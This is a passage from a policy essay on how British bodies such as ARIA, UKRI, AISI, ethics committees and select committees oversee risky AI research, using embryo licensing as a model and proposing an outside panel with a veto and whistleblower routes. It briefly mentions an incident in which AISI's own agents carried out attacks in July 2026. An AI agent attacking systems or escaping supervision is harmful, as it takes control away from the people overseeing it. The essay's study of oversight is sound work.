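Deciding which four would be harder than it is for embryos. An inspector can easily tell whether a laboratory has a human embryo and whether it has kept it past the 14-day limit. No such line defines a dangerous model, so an AI licence would have to apply to activities, such as removing an advanced model's protections or letting an agent use the internet unsupervised. Embryos also come from clinics that the HFEA licenses, which makes secret research difficult. The state has similar control over its own supercomputers, but a team refused time on Isambard-AI can rent processors from a company.

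In 1985, before any law required it, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary authority to license embryo research in Britain. A government inquiry led by Mary Warnock had recommended a regulator the year before. The voluntary authority visited laboratories and approved projects until the HFEA took over in 1991. UKRI and ARIA could set up a similar authority for AI now. It would have more force over the teams they fund than the 1985 authority had over embryo researchers, because UKRI and ARIA could refuse to pay anyone who ignored it.

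### University ethics committees

University ethics committees are the outside check that most researchers encounter. They can stop a project by withholding approval, but many AI projects don't need their approval.

The committees also struggle with the AI projects they do review. *Looking before we leap*, a 2022 report by the Ada Lovelace Institute with the University of Exeter and the Alan Turing Institute, found that the committees lacked the resources, expertise and training to assess AI research. Their methods came from medicine, where the people at risk are usually those taking part, while AI research can harm people who have never heard of it. Most reviews happen once, at the start, before the team knows what its model will be able to do.

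Stanford University tried a different arrangement, which Michael Bernstein and colleagues describe in *Ethics and society review* (2021). Researchers who had won money from one of its AI programmes couldn't receive it until they had written down their project's risks to society and discussed them with a panel from several disciplines. The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year. The problems it raised most often included harm to minority groups and dual use. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% said the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

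These figures are encouraging for such a cheap scheme, but they come from researchers describing their own behaviour to the university that funds them. They also measure changes to plans, which may not make the research safer. A British university could copy the scheme within a term. It should add someone from another university to the panel, because colleagues may hesitate to block a grant that helps fund their own department.

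### Advisers, auditors and MPs

Advisory boards often provide less oversight than they appear to. ARIA lists eight external advisers, including Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Gur told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that they have no role in governance, don't see confidential information, and serve mainly to show talented people that the agency is ambitious. The independent boards that will advise the new university laboratories in London and Oxford should see much more, but they meet quarterly and have no veto, so a laboratory can ignore their advice.

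The National Audit Office has no stake in whether the research succeeds. Its head, the Comptroller and Auditor General, must examine ARIA's accounts every year, though the office can't legally question the merits of a policy. Audits are also slow. ARIA's accounts for the year from April 2025 reached Parliament on 15 July 2026, more than fifteen months after some of the spending. And because the auditors are looking for misspent money, they would have nothing to report about a dangerous experiment that stayed within budget.

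Select committees can ask about anything, and in one morning MPs established that ARIA's climate experts couldn't stop a project and that its rules on departing staff were unfinished. This was the committee's first hearing with ARIA, which had been open for more than two and a half years and had committed about £450 million. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, recalled Vallance's earlier advice to leave the chief executive alone. Gur thought hearings were important but would probably be "boring" if they came too often. He may be right about scientific progress, which is slow, but safety can change in a weekend, and MPs can only ask about it afterwards.

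AISI understands dangerous AI better than any of these bodies. ARIA signed a collaboration agreement with it in July 2025, so the two already have a way to share expertise. But AISI funds research, conducts its own and tests other people's work. If one of its grants produced something dangerous, its staff would be investigating a project their colleagues had chosen. It also has no legal power over a laboratory it doesn't fund. AISI planned an outside review after its own agents' attacks in July 2026. Its work should always have outside review, preferably before an incident.

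The table shows how each body fares on the four tests. The judgements are approximate. They concern dangerous AI research, except in the rows on climate and embryos.

| Overseer | Sees the facts in time | Understands them | Doesn't depend on success | Can halt the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIA's board | Partly: four meetings a year | Yes | No: it answers for ARIA's results | Yes, but it leaves projects to the executives |
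| Ministers | Only if someone alerts them | With advice | No: they want growth | Yes, on national security grounds |
| ARIA's climate-cooling committee | Yes | Yes | Mostly, though ARIA chose the members | No |
| HFEA | Yes, before work starts and at inspections | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| University ethics committee | Usually once, at the start | Often not | Partly: members are colleagues | Yes, if the project has to apply |
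| Laboratory's advisory board | Partly: quarterly | Yes | Mostly | No |
| National Audit Office | No | The money, rarely the AI | Yes | No |
| Select committee | No | Partly | Yes | No |
| AISI | Only if the laboratory shares them | Yes | Not for research it funds | Only its own work and grants |

Only the HFEA passes every test, and it does not regulate AI. The quickest improvement would be to give people who already understand the work the power to halt it. UKRI can suspend a grant under the grant's terms, so it could promise in advance to do so whenever a named panel of outside experts asks. The panel would need to see incident reports as they arrive, and one member would have to be on call.

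### The case for leaving researchers alone

British science has a long tradition of keeping politicians away from individual projects. The Haldane principle, named after a politician who chaired an inquiry into government in 1918, holds that researchers are the best judges of research proposals. Parliament put a version of it into law in 2017, requiring ministers who fund or direct UKRI to have regard to the idea that decisions on individual proposals are best made after evaluating their quality and likely impact, for example by peer review.

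The principle is a good reason not to let a minister approve grants one by one, but it doesn't justify letting scientists decide alone how much danger the public should accept. Knowing whether an experiment will work doesn't give someone special authority over other people's safety. The HFEA has licensed embryo research for 35 years without ministers choosing the projects.

Gur's worry about committees is more serious. ETC Group quotes Clifford as wanting "as few veto points as possible", and the arithmetic is on his side. Suppose five bodies each have to approve a bold idea, and each independently turns down one in five. Then only

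0.8^5 ≈ 33%

of bold ideas survive. Committee members also have a reason to be cautious. They may get the blame for an accident, but nobody will blame them for a vaccine that never existed.

The panel should have one veto, which it can use only when a project could seriously harm people outside the laboratory, and never because the idea is strange or unlikely to work. ARIA would therefore still be free to fund projects that might fail. The panel should give written reasons for stopping a project, which it can keep confidential if publishing them would be dangerous, and the team should be able to appeal to people who are not on the panel.

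Delay is a drawback. Niakan waited four months, which is nearly half the length of a nine-month AI Scientist project, and in a field moving this fast the research question might be out of date by the end. A panel with four cases a year could work much faster. It could also hold back only the step that worries it, as the research councils did with SPICE's balloon.

Box-ticking is harder to prevent, because a signature doesn't show how carefully the reviewer read the form. It tends to happen when reviewers have hundreds of nearly identical forms, so a panel that sees very few projects has a good chance of avoiding it. The panel should publish how many projects it has refused, changed or paused. Ten years without any changes would suggest that nobody is reading the applications, unless British researchers are extraordinarily careful.

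Strict oversight would probably also drive some projects abroad, as critics warn, and a dangerous model built in another country can still hurt people in Britain. But embryo research offers some evidence that strict rules can attract researchers too. In 2001, as American politicians argued over whether to fund research on embryonic stem cells, Roger Pedersen, a leading researcher, left San Francisco for Cambridge. British rules were strict, but they were settled, and a scientist who followed them could expect to keep working. AI researchers who rely on public money and free computer time would also find it expensive to leave. And the state has no duty to fund an experiment just because another country would allow it.

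### Protecting people who raise concerns

An outside panel can act only on problems it is told about. The first person to notice a problem is often a junior researcher who reads the logs, and reporting it to the panel might mean accusing the professor who writes her references.

Under rules Parliament introduced in 1998, a British employer can't lawfully sack or punish a worker for reporting certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger if she reasonably believes the report is in the public interest. A confidentiality agreement can't take this right away. The protection is strongest when she tells her employer. It also covers reports to official bodies on a government list, such as the Health and Safety Executive, and, under stricter conditions, reports to journalists.

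The law fits AI research badly. It protects workers, and a doctoral student living on a stipend often isn't one. The list of official bodies was not drawn up with dangerous AI in mind, and telling a research funder isn't automatically protected. The danger must also be "likely", which an appeal tribunal in 2003 read as more probable than not. That would exclude a researcher who thinks her laboratory has a 5% chance of causing a disaster, even though she may be right to be alarmed and a sensible funder would want to know.

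Funders could fix much of this through their grant terms. If an employer has a procedure that authorises staff to report to someone else, the law treats a report to that person as a report to the employer. UKRI could require every university it funds to authorise reports to the outside panel, which would give staff the strongest protection available. It could extend the same promise by contract to students and visitors, and cover any honest concern about serious harm, however unlikely the harm.

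ARIA's whistleblowing policy covers its own staff and the contractors who work alongside them. ARIA received no claims in 2025–26, which isn't surprising with only 86 staff. Most of the people who might see an AI experiment go wrong work for the 200 teams that ARIA funds, and the annual report doesn't mention any way for them to raise a concern with ARIA directly. Adding a confidential address to every contract would cost almost nothing, but the messages would need to go to someone who didn't choose the project.
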